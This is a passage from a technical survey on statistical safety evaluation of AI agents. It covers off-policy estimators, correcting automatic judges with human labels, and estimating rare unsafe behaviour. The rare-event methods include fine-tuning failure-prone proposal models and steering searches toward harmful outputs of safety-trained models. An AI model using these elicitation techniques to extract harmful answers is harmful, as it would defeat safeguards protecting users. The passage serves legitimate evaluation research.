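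The tests used four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), ScienceWorld (science experiments described in text), ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Most settings used five versions of one target agent, which acted at random on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of steps. The last row of the table instead combines versions of two differently trained agents. The figures are rank correlations with the true scores, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

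| Setting | World model | Fitted Q | Doubly robust | Direct method | Importance sampling | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
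| HotpotQA, two agents | 0.81 | 0.12 | −0.64 | −0.45 | −0.52 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.61 | 0.48 |

The world model did best on average, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the last row requires distinguishing between differently trained agents. Judged by the paper's true scores, a rule that always ranks the more random version lower would score between 0.90 and 1.00 in the first five settings. It would equal the world model on HotpotQA and WebShop and beat it in the other three.

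The true scores are also uncertain, because they come from 64 to 128 real episodes per version. Liu and colleagues estimate standard errors of up to 6.3 percentage points. The actual standard errors are somewhat smaller because most success rates were low, but still as large as many of the gaps between neighbouring versions. On ScienceWorld, the five true scores correspond to 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 successes in 64 episodes. The 95% interval for the world model's correlation with the first ALFWorld agent runs from −0.91 to 1.00.

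A model that ranks agents correctly can also be far off on absolute values. The second ALFWorld agent succeeded in 25% of episodes when it made all its own choices and in none when it acted entirely at random. The world model predicted 79% and 78%, respectively. Such a model might help a developer choose between versions of an agent, but it couldn't support a claim about the probability of success or harm.

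Both parts of the doubly robust estimator were poor in this comparison, so it is not a fair test of doubly robust estimation in general. The weights were computed from stand-ins for the true action probabilities. The language model did not provide a probability for every action, so the fitted Q-model was applied as if the target agent would always take the action the Q-model rated highest. The plain direct method failed because its predictions did not depend on the target agent's actions, so it gave all five versions the same value.

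### Automatic judges and human labels

Evaluators can use the same correction when the expensive part is grading instead of running the agent. A language model can judge thousands of episodes cheaply, but its judgments may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct the average judgment. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, give its formula as

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(z̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [g(zᵢ) − f(zᵢ)]

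where f is the automatic judgment, g is the human label, the first sum covers N unlabelled cases and the second covers n labelled ones. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that both sets of cases come from the same distribution.

The lenient grader passes one unsuccessful episode in twenty, which raises agent A's score from 0.89 to 0.8955. If people label 200 episodes and the grader judges another 10,000, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for the 200 labels alone. People would have to label about 2,700 episodes to match this without the grader. But the correction depends on how many of the grader's rare mistakes appear in the 200 labelled episodes. There would be about one on average and none about a third of the time, so the usual confidence interval would be unreliable.

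How many labels the judge saves depends on how closely its judgments follow the human ones. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, use the judge as a control variate with an adjustable coefficient α:

corrected label = g − α(f − average of f)

Its variance is Var(g) − 2α Cov(g, f) + α² Var(f), which is smallest when α = Cov(g, f)/Var(f). The minimum is (1 − r²)Var(g), where r is the correlation between the automatic and human judgments. If automatic judgments are plentiful, the method therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction r², which is 94% for the lenient grader above.

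Savings were much smaller for human preferences between two chatbot answers. On Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4 as the judge saved an average of 12.2% of labels, and using a small judge called Skywork-8B saved 8.3%. Training Skywork-8B on existing human labels for other models raised its saving to 24.8%. On MT-Bench, a smaller collection of human preferences, the trained judge saved 12.6%. When used without human labels, even the trained judge had a large error that more judgments could not remove.

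A saving of 12.2% implies a correlation of 0.35. If the judgments and labels have equal variance, prediction-powered inference with the coefficient α fixed at 1 would increase the variance by about 30% at that correlation, and would help only if the correlation exceeded 0.5. Zhou and colleagues estimate α from the labelled cases, which adds a negligible bias. An evaluator can also estimate the correlation from a small pilot before collecting the rest of the labels.

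### Labels from an older agent

Human labels often cover an earlier model's episodes, and the judge may find that model's mistakes easier or harder to detect. Suppose the judge misses half of all harms, and the average correction in A's episodes is 0.01. The judge gives B a harm rate of 0.005, so adding A's correction produces 0.015 instead of the true 0.010. Weighting A's immediate deletions by 0.5 reduces the correction to 0.005, which gives the true rate. This weighted estimator is doubly robust, with the judge as its model.

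*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses such an estimator for the probability that people prefer one model's answers to another's. The estimate is correct in large samples if either the model of human preferences or the probabilities of the recorded answers are correct. But for long answers, nearly all the weights can be close to zero. Xiang and colleagues show that the correction then usually vanishes, leaving the judge's bias.

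OTROPE replaces the probability ratios with weights based on meaning. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It then weights the labelled answers so that together they resemble the new model's answers as closely as possible. It computes these weights with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. OTROPE doesn't require token probabilities, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar embeddings. This assumption could fail in safety evaluations, since a command that deletes a folder and one that deletes its only backup may have very similar embeddings.

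The table shows the average absolute error in the estimated rate at which people preferred each model's answers, using a combination of small judges.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
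| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, no correction | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the smallest error for all three models, although its lead over the doubly robust estimator for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is within the noise of ten repetitions. The importance sampling and doubly robust estimates used weights from a classifier because the models' token probabilities were unavailable. Xiang and colleagues report errors but not the number of labels saved. They tested only single answers and leave multi-step interactions to future work.

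### When the model and the weights are both poor

A doubly robust estimator needs only the weights or the model to be accurate, but for a new agent on long tasks both are likely to fail for the same reason. If the new agent often does things that the logging agent rarely did, the weights become extreme and there are few examples for fitting the model. If the logging agent never took an action, weighting cannot correct the model's estimate for that action. For example, if the logging agent always checks for a backup, the doubly robust estimate of A's harm probability is 0.10 times the model's estimate of the probability that deleting immediately causes harm, however many episodes there are.

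Van der Laan and Kallus offer a more cautious alternative for such cases. Their method counts only the reward that the target agent earns before it first does something the logs don't cover, which gives a lower bound on the agent's value if rewards are never negative. For safety, the evaluator should reward the absence of harm, because a lower bound on harm, which would be 0 in this example, doesn't limit how much harm A could do. If the reward is 1 for an episode without harm, the lower bound is 0.90, so A's harm probability is at most 0.10. In practice the bound is only as reliable as the fitted weights and the classifier that identifies what the logs cover.

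Liu and colleagues suggest using recorded data for a first ranking, then running real episodes of the agents that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart. Because the target agent produces these episodes itself, every importance ratio is 1 and coverage is no longer a problem. The control variate is still useful here. The evaluator can calculate V̂ from the agent's action probabilities, or estimate it without bias by sampling extra actions in each visited state without executing them. With known probabilities and a perfect model, the control variate would reduce the variance of B's success rate from 0.094 to 0.008 per episode. A poor model could increase the variance but would not bias the result.

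## Estimating the probability of rare unsafe behaviour

Agents A and B do harm often enough for an evaluator to count, but developers aim for much lower rates. If the harm probability is p, n episodes contain np harms on average, and the standard error as a fraction of p is

√(p(1 − p)/n)/p ≈ 1/√(np)

A relative error of 10% therefore requires observing about 100 harms. Agent A produces that many in about 5,000 episodes. An agent at the *ANI-Gamut* limit of one harm per 100,000 episodes would need ten million episodes.

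With too few episodes, the estimate is also skewed. In a sample of ten episodes of agent B, there is a 90% chance that none contains harm, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 10%, which is ten times the true rate.

### When no episode contains a harm

An agent gets through n independent episodes without a harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 episodes this is 13% for agent A and 37% for agent B, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence against either rate. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

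p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes with no unsafe behaviour, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such episodes.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of harms. If x of n episodes contain a harm, its 95% limits are the values of p that satisfy

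P(X ≥ x | p_lower) = 0.025

P(X ≤ x | p_upper) = 0.025

where X is the number of harms in n episodes. Software finds the lower limit as the 2.5% point of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and the upper limit as the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. With no harms, the lower limit is 0. For a one-sided bound, 0.05 replaces 0.025, and a single harm in 300 episodes raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, apply the interval to models with no failures in a million sampled maths problems. At 99% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.3 per million.

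Such a bound applies only to the kind of episode the evaluator ran. If all 300 episodes used the same folder and that folder had a second copy, none of them could have caused harm.

A benchmark's average can also be precise while the rates for individual prompts remain almost unknown. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. On 4,923 prompts, none of the five answers was unsafe, but five safe answers only bound a prompt's failure rate below 45%. In a separate run of 150 answers per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. The overall rate of unsafe answers was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%.

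Some of the 790 may be mistakes by the automatic judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 would flag 14% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 150 answers. Grading errors matter more for rarer behaviours. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the same judge would give an estimate about eleven times the true rate.

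### Sampling from an agent that fails more often

Importance sampling can reduce the number of episodes needed if the evaluator builds a logging agent, called the proposal, that fails often. The weight of an episode or answer y is again P(y)/q(y), where P is the target agent's distribution and q is the proposal's.

The ideal proposal is the target agent's own distribution restricted to failures:

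q*(y) = P(y)/p for every failure y, and 0 otherwise

Every draw would then be a failure with weight p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because it requires knowing p, but the aim is still to make every kind of failure more common by the same factor.

In the file-deletion example, the evaluator can control the agent's choices but not which folders have a second copy. The best proposal for estimating A's harm deletes immediately every time. A fifth of its episodes cause harm, and each harmful episode has a weight of 0.10. The variance per episode falls from 0.0196 to 0.0016, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes 400 episodes instead of about 5,000. For an agent that deleted immediately only once in 10,000 episodes, 400 episodes would still be enough, whereas plain sampling would need about five million.

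Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance into two parts:

(standard error/p)² = [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]/n

Here r is the proposal's failure probability, and χ² measures how much its mixture of failures differs from the target's. The first term is large when the proposal fails too rarely, and the second is large when it produces failures in the wrong proportions. Pushing the proposal harder towards failure usually reduces the first term but can increase the second.

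Mixing in the original distribution limits the damage. If the evaluator draws each whole episode from the target agent with probability λ and from the proposal otherwise, then

q_mix(y) = (1 − λ) q(y) + λ P(y)

and no weight can exceed 1/λ. For a rare event, the variance is then at most about 1/λ times that of plain sampling. Mixing also gives a valid bound when no failure appears, namely 3/(λn). With λ = 0.1 and 300 clean episodes, this is only 10%, the same bound that 30 clean episodes of the target agent would give.

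### Harmful answers from models trained to refuse

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied failure-seeking proposals to five small open-weight models. They first sent each of 313 harmful requests to each model 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

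The proposals were modified versions of each model that gave harmful answers more often. Angell and colleagues chose among them with the cross-entropy method, which selects the proposal that gives the highest weighted average log-probability to failures already found. They tuned this choice on 10% of the requests, drew 1,000 answers per request from the chosen proposal, and compared the weighted estimates with the counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. The weighted estimates mostly agreed with the counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy. Probabilities of around one in 10,000 could be estimated from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

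They also mixed in the original model, but token by token. This bounds the ratio for each token by 1/λ, but the ratio for a whole answer of T tokens only by (1/λ)ᵀ, which is too large to be useful for long answers.

The comparison supports the method only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. A single harmful answer among 10,000 gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, and the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answer in the 10,000, so the lowest remaining counts are probably too high on average. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are far below one in 10,000 and too small to confirm by counting.

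The estimates are more useful for showing how strongly the rate depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the paraphrase most likely to elicit one. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers in use.

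One approach treats the rate of unsafe behaviour as varying across requests. If F(t) is the share of requests with a rate of at most t, the probability that at least one of n new requests has a rate above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the highest rates among the other 70% well. But the split was random, so paraphrases of the same request fell on both sides, and entirely new requests would be a harder test.

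### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing harmless ones whose probabilities they could check. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token in a text of at most 50 tokens, written by GPT-2 Small or a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. At every position, they could read the model's probability of writing that token next. They added up these probabilities in each text, stopping once the token appeared, and averaged the totals over many texts. This gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability even if the token never appears in those texts. For the rarest events, this reference estimate had a relative standard error below 1.5%.

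Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely and penalises it for moving away from the original, adjusting the penalty according to the effective sample size of the importance weights. For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Even with training included, it reduced computation about 950-fold.

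A factor of ten is a loose standard, and plain sampling meets it with about 3/p samples, where p is the event's probability. That is just enough for a 95% chance of seeing the event once. For common events, the training uses more computation than it saves. When the event was three common words appearing in order, with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling.

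The gains were also smaller when the event could happen in more ways. The saving in computation was 35-fold for the rarest event that required three words in a fixed order and 11-fold for the rarest that allowed any order. A different approach, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), makes small changes to sampled texts and keeps those that score closer to the event. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their own test events, it found none of those with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

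Real harms may be harder to search for than tokens. Iterative Unalignment needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the failure, though it doesn't need examples of the failure. For an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes a database, the signal could be the probability of the delete command. A signal that is also high in harmless episodes wastes samples, but one that stays low in some harmful episodes can leave them almost absent from the proposal distribution.

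### Missing a whole kind of failure

A proposal under-covers a failure when it gives that failure too little probability compared with the probability under the target agent. The estimate can then be far too low and still have a narrow confidence interval.

Suppose that agent A has a second way of doing harm. In 1% of episodes, it checks for a backup, finds one and deletes that too, which brings its harm probability to 3%. The proposal that always deletes immediately never does this, so with 400 episodes it gives an estimate of about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 2.4%. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because all the weights are equal. The average weight doesn't reveal it either, because a good proposal also leaves out most harmless episodes.

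Drawing a tenth of the episodes from A makes the estimator unbiased, but a sample of 400 episodes would still contain no cases of the second kind of harm about two thirds of the time. Each case that did appear would add 2.5 percentage points to the estimate. The variance would be about 3.5 times that of plain sampling, so the evaluator would do better to draw all the episodes from A.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, provide real cases. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and measured how often it still wrote an insecure version, such as a comparison of secret keys whose running time leaks information. ALE uses a series of related models, indexed by a number α, in which the failure becomes more common as α rises. An unlabelled scan selects one value, α*, at which failures are frequent but not yet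 close to their maximum. The researchers then grade 1,024 answers from that model and extrapolate back to the target model at α = β:

log P(β) ≈ log P(α*) + (β − α*) s

Here P(α) is the failure rate at α, and s is the slope of its logarithm. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so one batch is enough to estimate s by averaging the derivative of each sampled failure's log-probability with respect to α. The extrapolation assumes that s stays constant all the way to the target.

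Reichherzer and colleagues compared the extrapolated estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. They also reweighted the same answers by importance sampling. The table shows five of the twelve rates from longer programming tasks. The middle columns give each estimate divided by the direct count, with 95% intervals. "Coverage" is the share of the directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures in the sampled batch.

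| Direct failure rate | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 1.31 (0.75–2.31) | 0.013 (0.008–0.020) | 0% |
| 0.00010 | 0.86 (0.38–2.42) | 11 (0.19–52) | 0% |
| 0.00008 | 0.12 (0.06–0.26) | 0.041 (0.021–0.091) | 12% |
| 0.0039 | 5.03 (3.22–8.20) | 1.32 (0.85–2.11) | 90% |
| 0.00009 | 1.86 (1.15–3.07) | 0.80 (0.50–1.33) | 94% |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, and the upper end of its interval was only 2% of the true value. In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight dominated the estimate. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation when coverage was high. Extrapolation avoided the worst errors but was wrong by a factor of five in one case and eight in another.

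An evaluator cannot measure coverage without the direct counts that these methods are meant to replace. Comparing the two estimates is a sensible check because a large gap reveals a problem, but both come from the same sampled failures and can be wrong together. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct sampled failures under the target model gives a guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate. Using several proposals that fail in different ways should also reduce the risk of missing a kind of failure.

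### Rare failures among many inputs

A rare failure can also come from an unusual input rather than an unlucky answer. Kim and colleagues studied this with nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. A model failed on a problem if the most common of its K answers was wrong. Failures were highly concentrated, and on one template 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

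They learned a proposal over inputs with ten rounds of the cross-entropy method. Each round sampled problems from the current proposal, then moved the probability of each name or number towards its weighted share of the failures. The final proposal mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution, which limits the importance weights to at most 10, 3.3 or 2 respectively. Here the limit applies to the whole weight because each draw is a complete input.

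The number of problems needed for a given precision fell by a factor of between 1 (no gain) and 156. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with a majority vote over K = 16 answers. With K = 4, the same model and template showed almost no gain, because a majority vote over only a few answers leaves more random errors, which cannot be predicted from the input. On another template, three models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%.

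Kim and colleagues reused stored answers instead of generating new ones for each repetition. They also excluded combinations of model and template that had too few failures, so the efficiency gains come from cases where plain sampling with a large budget could already find failures. For an agent, the equivalent inputs would be features of the task, such as whether a folder has a backup. The method would need a list of these features and a known distribution over them.

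### Dividing an episode into stages

Earlier work on agents tried to make rare successes measurable by dividing tasks into steps. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues proposed two such methods. The milestone method estimates the probability of reaching each milestone from the previous one and multiplies the results:

p ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

In the file-deletion example, harm requires an immediate deletion (probability 0.10) and a folder with no other copy (probability 0.20). With n trials of each stage, the product of the two estimated probabilities has a variance of about 0.0052/n, compared with 0.0196/n for n whole episodes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that dividing a task this way doesn't increase the variance if every success must pass through all the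 stages in order.

They then tested the method on ten agent tasks, with 100 trials per milestone and 100 whole episodes per task. The average success rate was 44% for the milestone method and 46% for whole episodes when an episode had to pass every milestone in order to count as successful. When any correct final answer counted, the whole-episode average rose to 58%, and the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks. On seven of them, the observed success rate was above the estimate's confidence interval. Two of those seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which could be noise in the 100 episodes. Others were large, such as an estimate of 39% against an observed 79% on a task of finding and solving a series of puzzles. The bias comes from agents that solve the task without passing every milestone in order, so it is also a form of under-coverage.

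In the expert best-of-N method, the agent writes several candidates for each step, and a human expert picks the first useful one from a list ordered by probability. If the choice at step j is number iⱼ on the list, the estimate is the product of 1/(iⱼ(iⱼ + 1)) over all steps. Accepting the first candidate therefore gives a factor of only 1/2, even if the agent would have taken that step almost every time. On a simple task of repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded in 96% of episodes, but the method estimated 0.4%, or (1/2)⁸. Højmark and colleagues found underestimates on all ten tasks, by factors from nearly 4 to more than 400. Underestimates are dangerous when an evaluator wants to know whether an agent could do something harmful.

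Newer methods also work in stages but don't fix one route. In weighted ensemble sampling, the evaluator pauses many partial outputs, copies those that look more likely to lead to the event and drops some of the others. The copies split the weight of the original, and the survivors take over the weight of those dropped, so the estimate stays unbiased. The original model writes every token, so the estimate doesn't need a long product of probability ratios. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal signals to decide what to copy, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

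*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which returned fewer estimates of zero. The paper also scores estimates with a loss that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety decisions.

### From single responses to whole episodes

The rarest events with reliable reference values come from the shortest outputs.

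| Study | Output | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Texts of up to 50 tokens | About 1 in a billion |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Short code completions | A few in 100,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Single answers without reasoning | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Kim and colleagues | Majority votes on maths problems | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Højmark and colleagues | Whole agent episodes | 3 in 100 |

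Only Højmark and colleagues tested whole agent episodes, and on nine of their ten tasks the agent succeeded at least a quarter of the time. *SCARCE* (2026) addresses multi-turn conversations in which a chosen fraction of users try to provoke a violation, but not agents that act through tools. Angell and colleagues give a multi-turn formula that multiplies the weights of all the responses, but leave testing it to future work. In an episode with thousands of tokens, that product would probably be as unstable as it is for ordinary logs.

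The evaluator can keep the weights manageable by replacing the agent only at a few dangerous decisions and letting the original agent make the others. The weight then has only a few factors, as in the file-deletion example. But the evaluator has to know where the dangerous decisions are, and harms that begin elsewhere remain as rare as before. Methods based on probability ratios also need token probabilities from both the target and the proposal.

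For whole episodes, plain sampling with an exact confidence interval is still the best-supported method, and its limits are easy to calculate. For example, if a type of misbehaviour had never appeared in the 54,000 coding tasks of OpenAI's simulation, and the tasks were independent, its rate there could still be as high as one in 18,000.

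## Bounding risk by enumerating part of the output tree

An evaluator who samples episodes learns about a harm only when it occurs in a sample. If the model's token probabilities are available, the evaluator can instead list some of the possible outputs, add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, and track how much probability remains unexamined. The probability of harm lies between the harmful total and that total plus the unexamined probability, although for long outputs this range is often too wide to be useful.

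### Lower and upper bounds

A model's possible replies to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds one token, and each leaf is a finished reply whose probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. For an agent, the tree also branches wherever the environment can respond in more than one way.

The probabilities of a node's branches add up to the probability of the node. At any moment, the total probability of 1 is therefore divided among outputs found to be safe, outputs found to be unsafe, and outputs not yet explored. If p is the harm probability, then

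P(unsafe) ≤ p ≤ P(unsafe) + P(unexplored)

The lower bound holds because p includes the probability of every unsafe output found so far. The upper bound is the value p would have if every unexplored output were unsafe.

Suppose the evaluator has found that outputs with a total probability of 0.90 are safe and outputs with a total probability of 0.01 are unsafe, and has not explored the remaining 0.09. The probability of harm is then between 1% and 10%. These figures arise in the file-deletion example if agent A has two commands for deleting the folder immediately and uses each with probability 0.05. The table adds one part of the tree at a time.

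| Part explored | Safe | Unsafe | Unexplored | Range for A's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that start with a check | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 to 10% |
| First command, only copy destroyed | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1% to 10% |
| First command, a copy survives | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1% to 6% |
| Second command, both outcomes | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | exactly 2% |

A confidence interval offers a weaker guarantee than the range from the tree. If an evaluator runs A for 100 episodes and sees two harms, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.2% to 7.0%, but the evaluator can't tell whether this is one of the intervals that miss the true value. Stopping as soon as the interval looks good also makes the stated confidence wrong. The range from the tree is valid whenever the evaluator stops, and further exploration can only narrow it. However, errors in the probabilities or the grader can make the range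 wrong.

The two approaches also work well together. In the second row of the table, the evaluator could sample only from the unexplored 0.09 and estimate its harm rate q, giving p = 0.01 + 0.09q. With 100 such samples, the standard error of p is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 100 ordinary episodes. The result is then an estimate with a confidence interval, but sampling error affects only the unexplored part.

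### Exploring the likeliest outputs first

The range narrows fastest if the evaluator resolves the most probable outputs first. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by always expanding the most probable unfinished text. Each expansion takes one forward pass, a single run of the model that gives the probability of every possible next token. The paper proves that no other order needs fewer passes to resolve every text with a probability above a chosen tolerance.

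In one example, a model is asked for a shell command that lists the files in a folder. A reply is a violation if it contains a command that deletes files or changes permissions, or if it mentions the password file. After eight passes, the safe replies found have a total probability of 58% and the violations found have a total of 9%, so the violation probability is between 9% and 42%. If the evaluator rejects a reply as soon as a forbidden command appears, five passes are enough to raise the lower bound to 17%. This shortcut is valid only if nothing the model writes later can undo the violation.

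Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five open-weight models would leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts with system instructions designed to provoke violations, and answers were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. A prompt counted as risky if its violation probability was certainly above 10%. The table shows how the required computation grew for Qwen3-4B on the code task.

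| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average width of the range | Prompts left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39 points | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25 points | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15 points | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took more than five times as many passes, and a third of the prompts were still undecided at the end. Email addresses were much easier because the model had few plausible answers, and 15 to 26 passes per prompt reduced the average width to at most 4.3 points.

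On toxic text, *BEAVER* identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a "sampling verifier", its main point of comparison. But this verifier adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it has drawn, rather than calculating a confidence interval. It therefore makes little progress when the model can phrase a toxic answer in many ways.

An ordinary confidence interval would have done far better. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average probability of a toxic answer was at least 76%, and *BEAVER* used an average of 511 passes per prompt. The same number of passes would generate about 16 full-length answers, and if five were toxic, the lower end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would be above 10%. *BEAVER* adds certainty on such prompts, but most evaluators would probably accept 95% confidence instead.

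Even that certainty holds only for one set of computed probabilities. When the researchers repeated the check, three to six of the 300 prompts changed category because the served model's token probabilities varied slightly from run to run.

For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the answer probabilities after each text. The bounds are certain for a given text, but any conclusion about the model as a whole still rests on a sample average. On the code task, the outcome often depended on the reasoning text. For one of the two models, nine of the ten prompts were risky after some texts and safe after others.

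### Searching for harmful outputs

Exploring by probability is a poor way to find rare harms. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search can stop without examining any harmful text less likely than that. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead direct the search towards outputs that look dangerous from the model's internal activity. Their method has four steps:

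1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from a model without safety restrictions.
2. Record the tested model's internal activations on both sets and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives a "harmful" direction.
3. Repeatedly expand the partial answer with the highest priority, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of how closely its activations match that direction.
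4. When the grader marks a partial answer as harmful, add its probability to the lower bound and stop expanding it.

The bound is valid even if the internal direction is inaccurate. A misleading direction makes the search less efficient, but the search still adds up only the probabilities of outputs that the grader has marked as harmful.

The researchers tested three small open-weight models on requests for help with crimes or dangerous materials. In most tests, the grader looked for words from a list. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens, enough for a few dozen ordinary answers at most. The first five tests covered 50 combinations of request, model and sampling settings. Sampling found no harmful answers in any of them, so the lower end of every Clopper-Pearson interval was 0, while the upper ends ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The tree search gave a positive lower bound in 48 of the 50 cases,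 but only two of these bounds exceeded one in a million. The largest was 1.34 in a million and the smallest was about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

A positive lower bound is weak evidence of danger, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. The bound shows that a model is unsafe only if it exceeds the rate the evaluator will accept. None of the 48 bounds reached even the limit of one in 100,000 that *ANI-Gamut* sets for damage to networks. The harmful texts the search found may be more useful than the bounds, since developers can train the model not to produce them.

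Even a very small lower bound on the probability of harm cannot show that a model is safe. In the last two tests, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 found harmful answers 2.5% to 10% of the time. In one case the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval was 2.7%, while the tree search gave a lower bound of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Both bounds were valid, but a reader who mistook the tree-search bound for an estimate would think harm was practically impossible. Showing safety requires an upper bound, and Nazeri and colleagues obtain upper bounds only from sampling.

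Wadhwa and colleagues also compared the two search methods on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, using their own implementation of the guided search and similar budgets. On the code task, exploring by probability identified 19 risky prompts for one model and 18 for the other, while the guided search identified 12 and 13. On toxic text, exploring by probability identified 8 and 47, and the guided search 6 and 20. The comparison covers violations with a probability above 10%, so it doesn't test which method is better at finding the rare harms the guided search was designed to find.

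### How much of the tree a search can cover

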